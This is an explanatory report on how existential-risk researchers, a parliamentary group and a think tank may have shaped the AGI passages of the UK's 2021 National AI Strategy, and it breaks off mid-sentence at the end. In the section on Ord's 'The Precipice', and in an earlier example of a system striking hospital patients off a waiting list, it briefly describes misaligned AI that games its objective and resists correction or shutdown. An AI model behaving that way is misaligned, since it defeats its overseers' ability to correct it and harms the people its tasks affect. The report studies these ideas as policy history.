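# Existential-risk researchers and the AGI commitment in the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

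## What the strategy said about AGI, and which groups had argued for it

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a ten-year plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital departments, published it on 22 September 2021. Ministers presented it to Parliament as Command Paper 525, a formal statement of policy without the force of law.

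Most of the plan concerns growth, skills and regulation, but in a short section near the end the government wrote that it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. A non-aligned system is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what people intend or value.

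For several years before 2021, researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, a parliamentary group and a think tank had pressed central government departments to prepare for dangers on that scale. Their concerns match the government's sentence closely enough to suggest that they may have influenced it.

### What most of the plan was about

Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, and Nadine Dorries, the digital secretary, each wrote a foreword, under a shared heading about making Britain a "global AI superpower". The strategy has three pillars. Pillar 1 covers investment in what researchers and firms need, such as postgraduate training, visas, data, computing power and private finance. Pillar 2 covers the spread of AI through the economy, with passages on copyright and patents, the health service, net zero and government purchasing of AI.

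Pillar 3 covers governance, mostly routine regulatory matters. The Office for AI promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, in which it would test the government's 2018 view that existing regulators could each handle AI in their own sector. Officials also planned a hub for technical standards and a "roadmap" for AI assurance, which means checking whether a system is safe, fair and works as its makers intend.

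A table near the front lists about forty actions. Three concern AI safety or catastrophic risk, including an update to the guidance on AI ethics and safety for public servants, and none mentions AGI. The press release for the launch, the UK government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, mentions neither AGI nor catastrophic risk. It covers research programmes, computing, copyright and standards, and quotes fifteen supporters, including a minister, the government's chief scientific adviser and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the AI company DeepMind. None of them represented the groups that had campaigned on extreme risks. Ministers use a release like this for the news they want reported, so the omission is weak evidence about what officials believed, but it suggests that nobody in government was trying to win attention with the AGI passages.

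### "The longer term"

The first of those passages is on pages 17 and 18, in the introductory part, under the heading "The longer term". Officials began sceptically, recalling that AI has gone through cycles of hype since the 1950s, each followed by an "AI winter", while the promised advances have always remained about twenty years off.

The officials wrote that although AGI may seem like science fiction, worry about unsafe AI and "non-human-aligned systems" extends well beyond the field's fringes. The government would look first at the economic and social effects of existing systems, but it took a "firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology's evolution, take seriously "the possibility of AGI and 'more general AI'", and actively direct the technology towards peaceful and human-aligned ends.

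The rest of the passage turned to the near term. It said that full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that "long before any system 'wakes up'", AI could disrupt society as the car and the internet did. The government accepted a responsibility to look at "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and at present-day dual-use threats, which come from technology with both benign and harmful uses.

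This promise commits the government to little. A government can watch a technology and take it seriously without doing anything in particular. Directing the technology is a much bigger undertaking that would need some means such as funding, law or an international agreement, and the officials named none in the passage. They did not define AGI either. A few paragraphs earlier they had given a working definition of AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but they used "AGI" and "more general AI" side by side without explaining the difference.

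The passage has three footnotes. Officials cited a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* for "non-human-aligned systems". They cited *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the claim that the concern is not a fringe one. They cited a 2021 paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for the stance on directing the technology. None of these sources came from the Cambridge centre, the Oxford centre, the parliamentary group or the think tank.

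*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, defended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed one of the centres in question. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had argued from his own poll that few experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell answered that Etzioni had asked only when such a system would arrive, whereas Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The officials therefore had a source for their remark about the fringes of the field, and part of its evidence came from Oxford. The footnote does not show how they found the article, which anyone interested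 in AI could have read in a magazine.

### "AI risk, safety, and long-term development"

The better-known sentence opens the last section of Pillar 3, on page 60. In it, the government says it takes seriously the risk of non-aligned AGI and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". This is more specific than the introduction, where the concern was the possibility of AGI. The word "non-aligned" means that the danger comes from the system's own aims or conduct, whatever its users want. The government does not say what the changes might be, and the sentence contains no date, no probability, and no mention of extinction or of people losing control.

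The strategy's next paragraph turns to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. At the end of it, officials wrote that the country needs protection from people who misuse AI and also from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

Under the strategy, the Office for AI would coordinate work across departments on long-term risk, and the government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly than before. It would use its powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene in business deals on security grounds, against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". A new research programme would support safety through its emphasis on AI theory, and central government would work with the security services to consider "narrow and more general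 AI as a top-level security issue". The last phrase is perhaps the most striking in the section because it brings AI beyond today's single-purpose systems into national security planning, though the government committed only to "consider" the issue.

Two of the ten numbered actions that close Pillar 3 come out of this section.

Under Action 9, the Office for AI would "coordinate cross-government processes to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". Officials wrote that this might include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure, both of which are preparations for an assessment. They did not specify which departments would take part, how anyone would judge accuracy in a field with so little data, whether the results would be public, or what ministers would do if the assessors concluded that the risk was high.

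Under Action 10, the government would work with national security bodies, the armed forces and "leading researchers" to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The action did not extend to prevention itself. Officials did not name the researchers. Staff at the Cambridge and Oxford centres would have been natural candidates, as would people at DeepMind or the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

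Neither action has a budget or a deadline, though Action 1, the white paper, has a publication date. The table at the front of the document gives rough periods for both actions but words them differently. One entry, which the web version schedules for the next six to twelve months, is a plan to "establish medium and long term horizon scanning functions" to make the government more aware of AI safety. Action 9 is the nearest equivalent, but it does not mention horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change). The table's version of Action 10, due in twelve months or later, is about learning which public sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which combines promoting AI and guarding against its risks in one task. These differences may be only loose editing, but anyone looking for the origin of the commitments has to explain both wordings.

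The government promised a detailed and measurable plan for the strategy's first stage later in 2021, and may have left some of the gaps for that plan to fill. At publication, though, the AGI commitments cost almost nothing. It is much easier to get other departments to accept an unfunded sentence than a new programme, so an outside group would have needed less influence to secure the AGI wording, and a single interested official could have added it.

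### The terms as people used them in 2021

The fear behind the word "non-aligned" concerns giving objectives to a system more intelligent than the people who wrote them. Dafoe and Russell were explicit that the danger need not come from any spontaneous, malevolent consciousness. Suppose a hospital tells a capable system to shorten its waiting list, and the system does so by striking patients off. It has pursued the target it was given, but the target was a poor statement of what the hospital wanted. With a weak system, staff notice and correct the mistake. Dafoe and Russell worried that with a system cleverer than its makers, the results would be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. They traced a clear statement of the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and wrote that nobody had solved it since. The officials who cited their article and then wrote of systems that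 "wake up" were using, if only in scare quotes, the picture that Dafoe and Russell had tried to dispel.

The campaigning groups placed misaligned AI within a wider class of extreme risks. Sixteen weeks before the strategy came out, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. A working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute (2021) used almost the same definition. *Future Proof* divided extreme risks into two kinds. Global catastrophic risks could bring great loss of life or value across the world, and many researchers take the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold. Existential risks could bring the premature extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The practical difference is that humanity could not meaningfully recover from an existential catastrophe. *Future Proof*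 counted a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" as an extreme risk.

The government's wording only partly matches this vocabulary. It used "extreme risks" in the introduction and "catastrophic risks" in Action 10, both in ways that fit the groups' definitions, but it defined neither term. "Existential risk", the phrase in the Cambridge centre's name, is absent from the AGI passages except in the title of the magazine article. Officials may have found it too alarming for a plan about growth, or it may never have been in the drafts. "Extreme risk" and "catastrophic risk" are also ordinary English, and civil servants who plan for floods and pandemics had their own reasons to use them. "Non-aligned" is better evidence of the groups' influence because it was a specialist term in this sense in 2021, though Russell's book alone could have supplied the idea.

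### The groups

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, researches threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees was one of its founders. The Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford, was Bostrom's centre for research on humanity's long-run prospects, and it housed the Centre for the Governance of AI. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations brought together MPs and peers who wanted Parliament to give more weight to people not yet born. Like all such groups, it was informal and had no official powers or public funding. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a non-profit that "connects policymakers to leading academics" working on long-term problems, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's profile *Angus Mercer*.

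The four groups were connected. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, were both research affiliates of the Cambridge centre. Mercer had worked at the Department for International Development and Dannreuther at the Cabinet Office. Sam Hilton, who helped to coordinate the parliamentary group, was also a Cambridge affiliate. Ord and colleagues credit *Future Proof* to all three, along with Oxford and Cambridge researchers. If an official heard the same point from the think tank, the parliamentary group and a Cambridge academic, it might have had a single origin. The overlap also gave a small circle of people several ways to reach government officials.

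Many other people also advised on AI. The government credited its AI Council, an independent expert committee, with the central role in gathering evidence for the strategy. None of the sixteen recommendations in the council's *AI Roadmap* concerns AGI.

It is easy to show that these groups made the argument about AGI before the government did. Crediting them with the strategy's wording requires evidence that their argument reached the people who drafted or approved the text, and that it influenced them. Evaluators call this attribution. It is harder to establish counterfactual impact, meaning how likely it is that the words would have been missing without the groups. Officials who had read Russell, or who knew the GCHQ paper, might have written something similar unprompted.

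## How the Cambridge and Oxford centres brought their research to government

Researchers at two Cambridge centres and two Oxford centres made their case about AGI to Parliament from at least 2016, and some also advised civil servants. Much of what they wrote is public, so readers can compare their requests with what the government later promised.

### The centres

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012 with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its subjects include climate change, engineered diseases and AI. In 2016 Price also became director of the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies only AI, from its present social effects to its distant future. The Leverhulme Centre's partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart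 Russell taught. The two Cambridge centres ran a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, partly to put their policy recommendations into practice.

Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Governance of AI began there in 2018 under Allan Dafoe. The 2021 strategy cites the magazine article that Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016, two years before he started leading the centre.

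The Centre for the Governance of AI left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, while both Cambridge centres stayed open. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) recounts FHI's "rise and fall".

### Evidence to select committees

Staff from the centres gave evidence to three select committee inquiries relevant to AI. Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who investigate a subject and make recommendations, which ministers normally respond to but need not accept.

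The Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first inquiry, on robotics and AI, in 2016. In his written evidence that April, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price explained the term AGI to MPs and told them that it might be only decades away and that nobody knew whether its effects would be good or bad. He also passed on Russell's opinion that it would be the biggest event in human history. Russell's views had therefore reached Parliament through Cambridge five years before officials cited his book.

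Price made one request, for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to "monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI". He argued that its remit had to be explicitly long-term because short-term concerns would otherwise push everything else aside. In 2021 the government gave the Office for AI a similar job, coordinating work on long-term risk across departments, though the resemblance is loose and five years had passed since Price's request.

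Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, appeared before the same committee on 24 May 2016. According to the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, he reported surveys in which the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. Asked what legislators should do, he said it was too early for them to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions. They should instead make sure that rules for near-term systems would still work if those systems became radically more capable.

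He also wanted more research on how to verify that a learning system does what its makers intended. The chair asked whether it was too early for that. He replied that it would be for most technologies, because research gets easier as the technology nears completion. He thought only the possible scale of the change justified starting early on this one.

In its October report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on AI to set principles for the technology and advise on any regulation needed to limit its progress. The commission resembled Price's proposal but had a much wider remit. The Oxford Martin School (2016), to which FHI belonged, identified transparency, bias and accountability as the report's particular concerns.

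The House of Lords held the second inquiry, on AI generally, in 2017. Simon Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote most of the centre's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Its three parts covered catastrophic risk from future advances in AI, who would share in the benefits, and how governments might reduce or worsen the risks. The Leverhulme Centre sent a separate submission, written mostly by its executive director, Stephen Cave.

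Bostrom gave oral evidence on 10 October 2017. The UK Parliament volume of oral evidence lists him in a session with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. He seems to have passed up the chance to put the argument of *Superintelligence* to peers in person. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary friendly to his ideas, records that he "didn't go into the risks", although FHI's written evidence discussed them explicitly and offered help with policy. The commentator urged the Lords to accept the offer.

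The third inquiry, by the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, examined how the government prepares for emergencies. It was the closest in time to the strategy, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had direct access to it. CSER announced in February 2021 that its founder Rees and its affiliate Des Browne, a former defence secretary, both sat on the committee. Another member, Lord Clement-Jones, later told the Lords that Rees's writing had encouraged him to join and that he had hoped to address existential risks from technologies such as AI (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

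Beard and Cave, the Cambridge witnesses, said almost nothing about AGI when they testified on technological risk to the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 13 January 2021. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) shows them discussing how to assess risk. Cave compared AI to steam power, saying that peers who studied the steam engine two centuries ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. He wanted officials to start from the outcomes they feared, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI made each one more likely. Beard complained that the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified ranking of threats, covered only the immediate future. The witness who raised existential risk from AI was John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, who said that experts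 disagreed about it, with Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other.

Avin, Sundaram and colleagues set out CSER's definitions of extreme risk for the same committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. They asked for more regular and formal horizon scanning across government, risk assessment early in the purchase of new technology, and British leadership on international AI rules. The closest they came to mentioning AGI was a reference to "existing and future AI policy issues". Their requests concerned general resilience and would make sense to someone who thought AGI impossible.

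One of them does have a counterpart in the strategy, whose table of actions includes "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" for AI safety. But Lord Willetts said at the January session that other parts of government already did some horizon scanning, so officials did not need to learn the phrase from CSER. The committee's own report came out on 3 December 2021, ten weeks after the strategy and too late to affect it.

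### *The Precipice* and Toby Ord's plan for an AI risk unit

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, made the case to the public in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Unaligned AI accounted for more than half of that, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, one in ten thousand.

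Ord reasoned that people control the planet's future because of their mental abilities. If researchers built systems that surpassed those abilities, people would stay in control only if the systems shared people's goals or obeyed them, and nobody yet knew how to ensure either. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist being corrected or switched off, since either would stop it from achieving them. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he split his one-in-ten estimate into a roughly even chance that such systems arrive this century and a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

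Neither number comes from a model or a record of past cases. Ord acknowledged this in a passage of the book quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, where he asked readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise because he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. He was less careful when writing for government. In the summary of *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) gave "roughly a one in six chance" as a reason for reform without qualifying it, and he wrote that he had calculated it. The word "estimates" appears in the annex, in the caption to the table of risks. An official who read only the summary could easily have mistaken one philosopher's judgement for a research finding.

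Most of Ord's plan concerned resilience to every kind of extreme risk. He proposed a Chief Risk Officer for the whole government, an independent institute to audit the work, and eight small units inside departments, at a total cost of £8.26 million a year. He also sent the "three lines of defence" scheme to the Lords risk committee in *Three lines of defence*.

One of the eight units was specifically for AI. Ord wanted to place it in the business department, one of the Office for AI's two parents, with three civil servants and a running cost of £260,000 a year. Experts from FHI and CSER prepared a list of projects for it:

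- a body of six AI experts, perhaps at the Alan Turing Institute, to track progress in AI and its effects, including on the likelihood of global catastrophe (£570,000 a year);
- sixteen new posts for technical specialists across government, with a small team to run the recruitment scheme (£1.62 million a year);
- a pool of computing power, free or subsidised, for socially beneficial uses of AI and for research on safety, security and alignment (no cost given).

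This list is closer to the strategy than anything else the centres requested. The government undertook to monitor AI progress more precisely, and under Action 9 it might evaluate its own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The strategy therefore has something similar to each of Ord's three projects. The timing fits too, since Ord called the Integrated Review of March 2021 "new" and referred to the government's "upcoming AI strategy" as a place to deal with extreme risks. He was evidently trying to influence the document before officials had finished it.

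However, the government did not adopt the proposed unit or funding, and anyone advising on AI policy in 2021 might have recommended more computing power and more experts. The working paper is addressed to government in general, and nothing in it shows that the Office for AI received a copy.

### Meetings, personal advice and consultations

Direct contact with civil servants is the route most likely to change a draft, but it has left the thinnest public record. In 2017 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentioned "our meetings with civil servants" without naming a department or a subject. Beard told the Lords in January 2021 that he and his colleagues talked to "a variety of civil servants" and found a lot of appetite for longer-term thinking, although practice had not caught up. CSER also ran workshops on disinformation with the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science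 and Technology Laboratory, a government research agency. These contacts show that officials knew CSER and were willing to talk to it, but none of the descriptions mentions AGI.

Ord had the most senior contacts. His biography in *Future Proof* lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies he had advised by June 2021. It does not give dates or topics, so the advice could have been anything from a long series of briefings on AI to a single talk about pandemics. Bostrom had also advised government departments some years earlier, according to REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an earlier Oxford statement about his work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* leaves out policy advice because there were so many such events and it was unclear which mattered.

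The best evidence that officials were paying attention to the centres comes from a consultation in July 2021, two months before the AI strategy. The Cabinet Office was asking for views on a National Resilience Strategy, a separate plan for coping with emergencies. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, wrote that the government needed to "follow and understand the work" of organisations like FHI on humanity's prospects against AI and other threats. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes the remark.

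CSER replied on 27 September, five days after the AI strategy came out. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, welcomed the AGI sentence and quoted it in full. They noted with approval that the government planned to support monitoring and research infrastructure, "a key theme of CSER's work". They did not claim that CSER had put it there. They went on to ask for more:

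- public investment in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems;
- ways for developers to prove claims about safety, such as outside audits;
- a clearer account of how government would respond if CSER or FHI reported that an existential risk had risen.

The last request responded to an odd position in the Cabinet Office's paper. Officials expected CSER and FHI to monitor existential risks and report changes in their likelihood, but thought it might "not be practicable" for government to plan for the unlikely ones. The Cabinet Office was therefore inclined to leave existential risks largely to academics, while the Office for AI was preparing to tell Parliament that it took AGI seriously. Officials' views evidently differed that summer, which makes it harder to attribute the AI wording to Mordaunt's interest.

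Maas and colleagues also noted that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, the day the AI strategy appeared. Someone in Downing Street had therefore read Ord, but the speech was mainly about climate change, and a speechwriter with a copy of *The Precipice* would be enough to explain the quotation.

### Objections to the centres' focus

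Parliament heard from opponents as well. Nick Wallace of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, responded to the same Lords inquiry as CSER and FHI. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace (2017) saw "little to no evidence" for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, in which he included human extinction, mass job losses and bias. In 2018 the AI researcher Joanna Bryson spoke in Parliament immediately before Bostrom, and Bryson (2018) later published two corrections she would have made to his talk if she had spoken after him. She also co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with FHI and CSER staff that year.

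A related complaint is that focusing on distant dangers draws attention away from present ones. The roboticist Noel Sharkey made this complaint in 2023, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He said there was no evidence of an existential threat and pointed to inaccurate and biased systems already used in policing and recruitment.

Price had answered both complaints in 2016. He warned MPs against putting the issue off because it seemed too much like science fiction or because other questions about AI looked more pressing. He wrote that AI companies had strong commercial reasons to keep moving towards general systems, and that the expertise needed to deal with them would take years to build. Maas and colleagues added that some estimates put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, which sounds negligible but comes to nearly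 60 percent over a child's lifetime. This is a good reason for governments to consider risks over decades, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because nobody has a reliable annual figure for that risk.

The critics with the most inside knowledge worked at the centres themselves, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field should become more diverse, make its policy recommendations more democratic, and study human extinction separately from particular moral views about the future. They also feared that the field's assumptions were open to "securitisation", which means treating a problem as a security emergency that justifies exceptional powers. British officials had just promised to consider AI "as a top-level security issue".

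Some of their colleagues partly shared this worry. Maas and colleagues recommended citizens' assemblies so that the public could help decide which risks the government should reduce. Avin and colleagues had asked peers to consider how policies on extreme risk could win genuine support across society. Ord's plan for a powerful Chief Risk Officer and an expert institute includes nothing similar.

### What the universities said they had achieved

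Every few years the UK assesses university research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and the results help decide how much public money each university gets. In the 2021 round, universities submitted short case studies of their influence outside academia between August 2013 and the end of 2020. Because the results affected their funding, they had a strong incentive to claim as much influence as they could document.

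The University of Oxford's *AI* credits FHI with effects on policy in Parliament. It links Cotton-Barratt's testimony, which it misdates to March 2016, to the Commons committee's proposed commission. But Price had asked in writing for a standing body the month before the hearing, and an MP had already raised the idea of a "central umbrella body" with the panel that preceded Cotton-Barratt's. *AI* also links Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence to the Lords' call for more PhD places in AI. Wendy Hall, who testified in the same session as Bostrom, is the more likely source, because she published a review for the government later that month that recommended the same thing.

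Even if every claim is true, the recommendations concern general principles, training and the misuse of research. FHI's staff had told Parliament about AGI, but Oxford could not cite a recommendation on it.

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* credits CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with increasing attention to existential risk around the world. It also reports that the parliamentary group CSER helped to create advised civil servants at the digital department, one of the Office for AI's two parent departments. It gives no date for this advice and does not say whether the advice concerned AI.

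Neither university supplied testimony from a serving British official. Oxford's one written testimonial on influence came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder of AI safety research, and Cambridge's came from charities, a Finnish professor and parliamentarians. Cambridge did report that "a UK Minister", whom it did not name, had praised the joint report on malicious uses of AI.

The two universities also did not mention the Office for AI or any government policy on AGI. The period they had to cover ended nine months before the strategy appeared, so they could not have claimed credit for its AGI commitment. They could have included a working relationship with the officials who later wrote the strategy, if one had existed by the end of 2020, although civil servants are often reluctant to sign testimonials and the writers had only 750 words. Cambridge's firmest evidence of a change in British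 politics came from the coordinator and the co-chair of the parliamentary group.

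## The parliamentary group for future generations

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, whose coordinator and co-chair had vouched for CSER's influence, grew out of a student research project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan belonged to a Cambridge student society that CSER had helped to start. In 2017 they compared how different countries represent people not yet born and made seven recommendations for the UK. *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, a charity with similar aims, summarises them. The students wanted an assessment of long-term risks for every new law and an expert panel to advise policymakers. They put an APPG first, as an easy place to start. Their list of risks included AI, pandemics and geoengineering.

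Jones and another student, Tildy Stokes, founded the group that October (Hilton 2021, *A little bit of funding goes a long way*). Its members elected Daniel Zeichner MP as chair and Martin Rees as one of the officers, and CSER housed the students who ran it. CSER (2017) said it hoped the group would lead to better discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk". After the students launched the group in Parliament in January 2018, they wrote in the *Huffington Post* that it would "focus on extreme technological risks", and CSER publicised the article. AI was therefore close to the group's original purpose, though it became less central once the group had paid staff.

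### What such a group can do

Any MPs and peers with a common interest can form an all-party parliamentary group (APPG). There are APPGs for parents and for health. Every group has to elect officers and register again after a general election (All-Party Parliamentary Health Group, *Registration Form for APPGs*, 2024). Parliament provides no staff, so charities or companies often pay for a secretariat to organise events and write papers on the members' behalf.

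A parliamentary group can bring experts to Westminster, run its own inquiries, and encourage members to write to ministers or apply for debates. Unlike a select committee, it cannot make a witness attend or oblige the government to answer a report. Its influence depends on members taking up its ideas or civil servants listening to them.

The secretariat said that it was not a lobby group and acted only through parliamentarians, but in practice the distinction was slight. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, say that the staff drafted notes, articles and parts of speeches for the group's members. The staff helped to write a speech in May 2021 in which Wera Hobhouse, a vice-chair of the group, told the Commons that the country had to plan for growing dangers, including "risks from future technologies". The debate contained nothing more specific about AI.

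### Staff, members and money

The group depended on students and volunteers for its first year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 members and held an event about every three months, but few parliamentarians attended. Grants then paid for Sam Hilton to work four days a week and Caroline Baylon one. Hilton had spent five years in the civil service, where he led the civil nuclear safety policy team, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*. He had also founded the London branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into reducing existential risk. Baylon came from defence research and think tanks. In their first fifteen months they spent about £38,000, ran 11 events and brought the membership to about 75.

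Brian and Hilton covered the next thirteen months, from June 2020 to June 2021. Natasha Brian had joined as the only full-time employee. The group grew from 80 to 108 members, about 7.5 percent of all MPs and peers, and held 13 events. It cost about £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff.

The group's money came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on existential risk. In the APPG for Future Generations' *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020), the staff noted that much of their funding came from groups "particularly interested in existential risks" and that they had to bear this in mind, but the plan's aims and targets do not mention AI. The largest share of staff time in 2020–21, about a quarter, went to a campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which would have required the government to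 assess how its policies affected people in the future. About an eighth went to work on national risk management.

The same plan distinguished getting government to adopt ideas that were already popular from making new ideas respectable, and the staff thought Parliament was better suited to the second. They could have affected the climate in which officials wrote about AGI without ever meeting the Office for AI, but such influence is very hard to trace. Brian and Hilton found that parliamentarians' use of the phrase "future generations" had risen to 3.6 times its 2013 level, and they acknowledged that only part of the increase came from their own briefings.

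### The group's work on AI

The group held its main event on AI, *How Do We Make AI Safe for Humans?*, on 19 July 2018. Rees chaired it, and CSER published a detailed account.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, spoke first. He expected AI to keep improving as a set of specialised tools, with no sudden leap past human ability. He said machines were unlikely to seize control, and that the real danger was people losing control by building systems too complex to understand or secure. Joanna Bryson, whose later corrections to Bostrom's talk are described above, focused on inequality and how AI would change work.

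Bostrom disagreed with both. He saw a very real chance of AGI within a few decades, because recent systems learned from raw data and could handle a much wider range of problems. He thought it virtually certain that such systems would eventually harm humanity if their makers could not control them as they became more powerful, and he said research on the problem was severely underfunded. Shahar Avin of CSER then asked what a government could regulate. He thought computing hardware was a much better target than algorithms, because ideas spread, although nobody yet knew enough about how people were using the hardware.

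Attendees heard the case for worrying about misaligned AGI from its best-known advocate, along with two expert reasons to doubt it. However, CSER did not record who attended, and the strategy came three years later. The event was part of a series on technological risk. In PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term*, the group's next chair, Bambos Charalambous MP, wrote that it had just finished that series and announced an inquiry into long-term policymaking.

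In 2019 the group's coordinator wrote a list of AI safety policies for governments, later posted on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, as *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* (weeatquince, 2022). The person behind that username signs a later post as Sam and describes running the group's secretariat from 2019 to 2021, which identifies him as Hilton. He called the notes a personal project from before he began working on future generations, but they cite a Lords report that he dates to May 2019, two months after he started the job.

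Hilton took his ideas from nuclear safety. He wanted an independent regulator staffed by technical experts, more scientific expertise inside government, and assessments of catastrophic risk that looked at least twenty years ahead. He also proposed that the government should recognise the extreme risk from "transformative AI", a category that includes AGI, and make someone responsible for it. This proposal was the closest to the strategy's AGI commitment, but Hilton listed it among the steps for "further down the line". He wrote that experts disagreed so much that it was not clear a government would be sensible to recognise the risk yet. By 2022 he thought governments did not need to recognise it explicitly, provided their regulations would still work if the danger arrived.

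Hilton posted the notes on the forum on 16 December 2022, almost fifteen months after the strategy came out, so officials could not have read them there while drafting it. He had written them in case he got to talk to sympathetic policymakers, and was not sure he had ever meant to publish them. He may have made some of the same points in conversation. The University of Cambridge said that the group had advised civil servants at the digital department. Brian and Hilton also mention advice to civil servants, but they name neither the department nor the subject.

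### The Lords committee on risk planning

In 2020 the group helped create the House of Lords committee to which Ord, Avin and others gave evidence. Rees and sixteen other members backed a request for an inquiry into how the UK prepares for future risks. The Lords agreed in April, and the committee was one of three special inquiry committees set up that year.

In its first impact report, the APPG for Future Generations argued that the inquiry would probably not have happened without the group, because nobody else was calling for one. This claim is fairly convincing, since the members made a specific request to a body that could grant it and got what they asked for within months. The pandemic had just reached Britain and must have helped, but the staff thought most of the attention was on pandemics alone, and the group had asked for something broader.

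People in this network could make their case to the committee, as Hilton did in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. The committee has little bearing on the AGI sentence, however, because its witnesses hardly discussed AGI at the hearing on technology and its report came too late to influence it.

### The promise to review risk assessment

Brian and Hilton were proudest of the government's promise "to review our approach to risk assessment", made in its March 2021 Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. The group believed that one of its papers had helped persuade ministers to make the promise.

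Hilton and Baylon wrote the paper, *Risk management in the UK* (2020), as research affiliates of CSER. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Our research*, they interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, mostly in 2019, from departments including the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. They asked how well the UK had prepared for a pandemic and what would prepare it for other disasters. Graham Stuart, a Conservative MP, and Labour's Charalambous each wrote a foreword to the paper. In his evidence to the Lords, which drew on the paper, Hilton wanted the government to help departments make better risk plans and hold them to account for the results. He also recommended adopting the private sector's "three lines of defence" and chief risk officers, as Ord did in his proposal the following year.

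Brian and Hilton set out what happened next:

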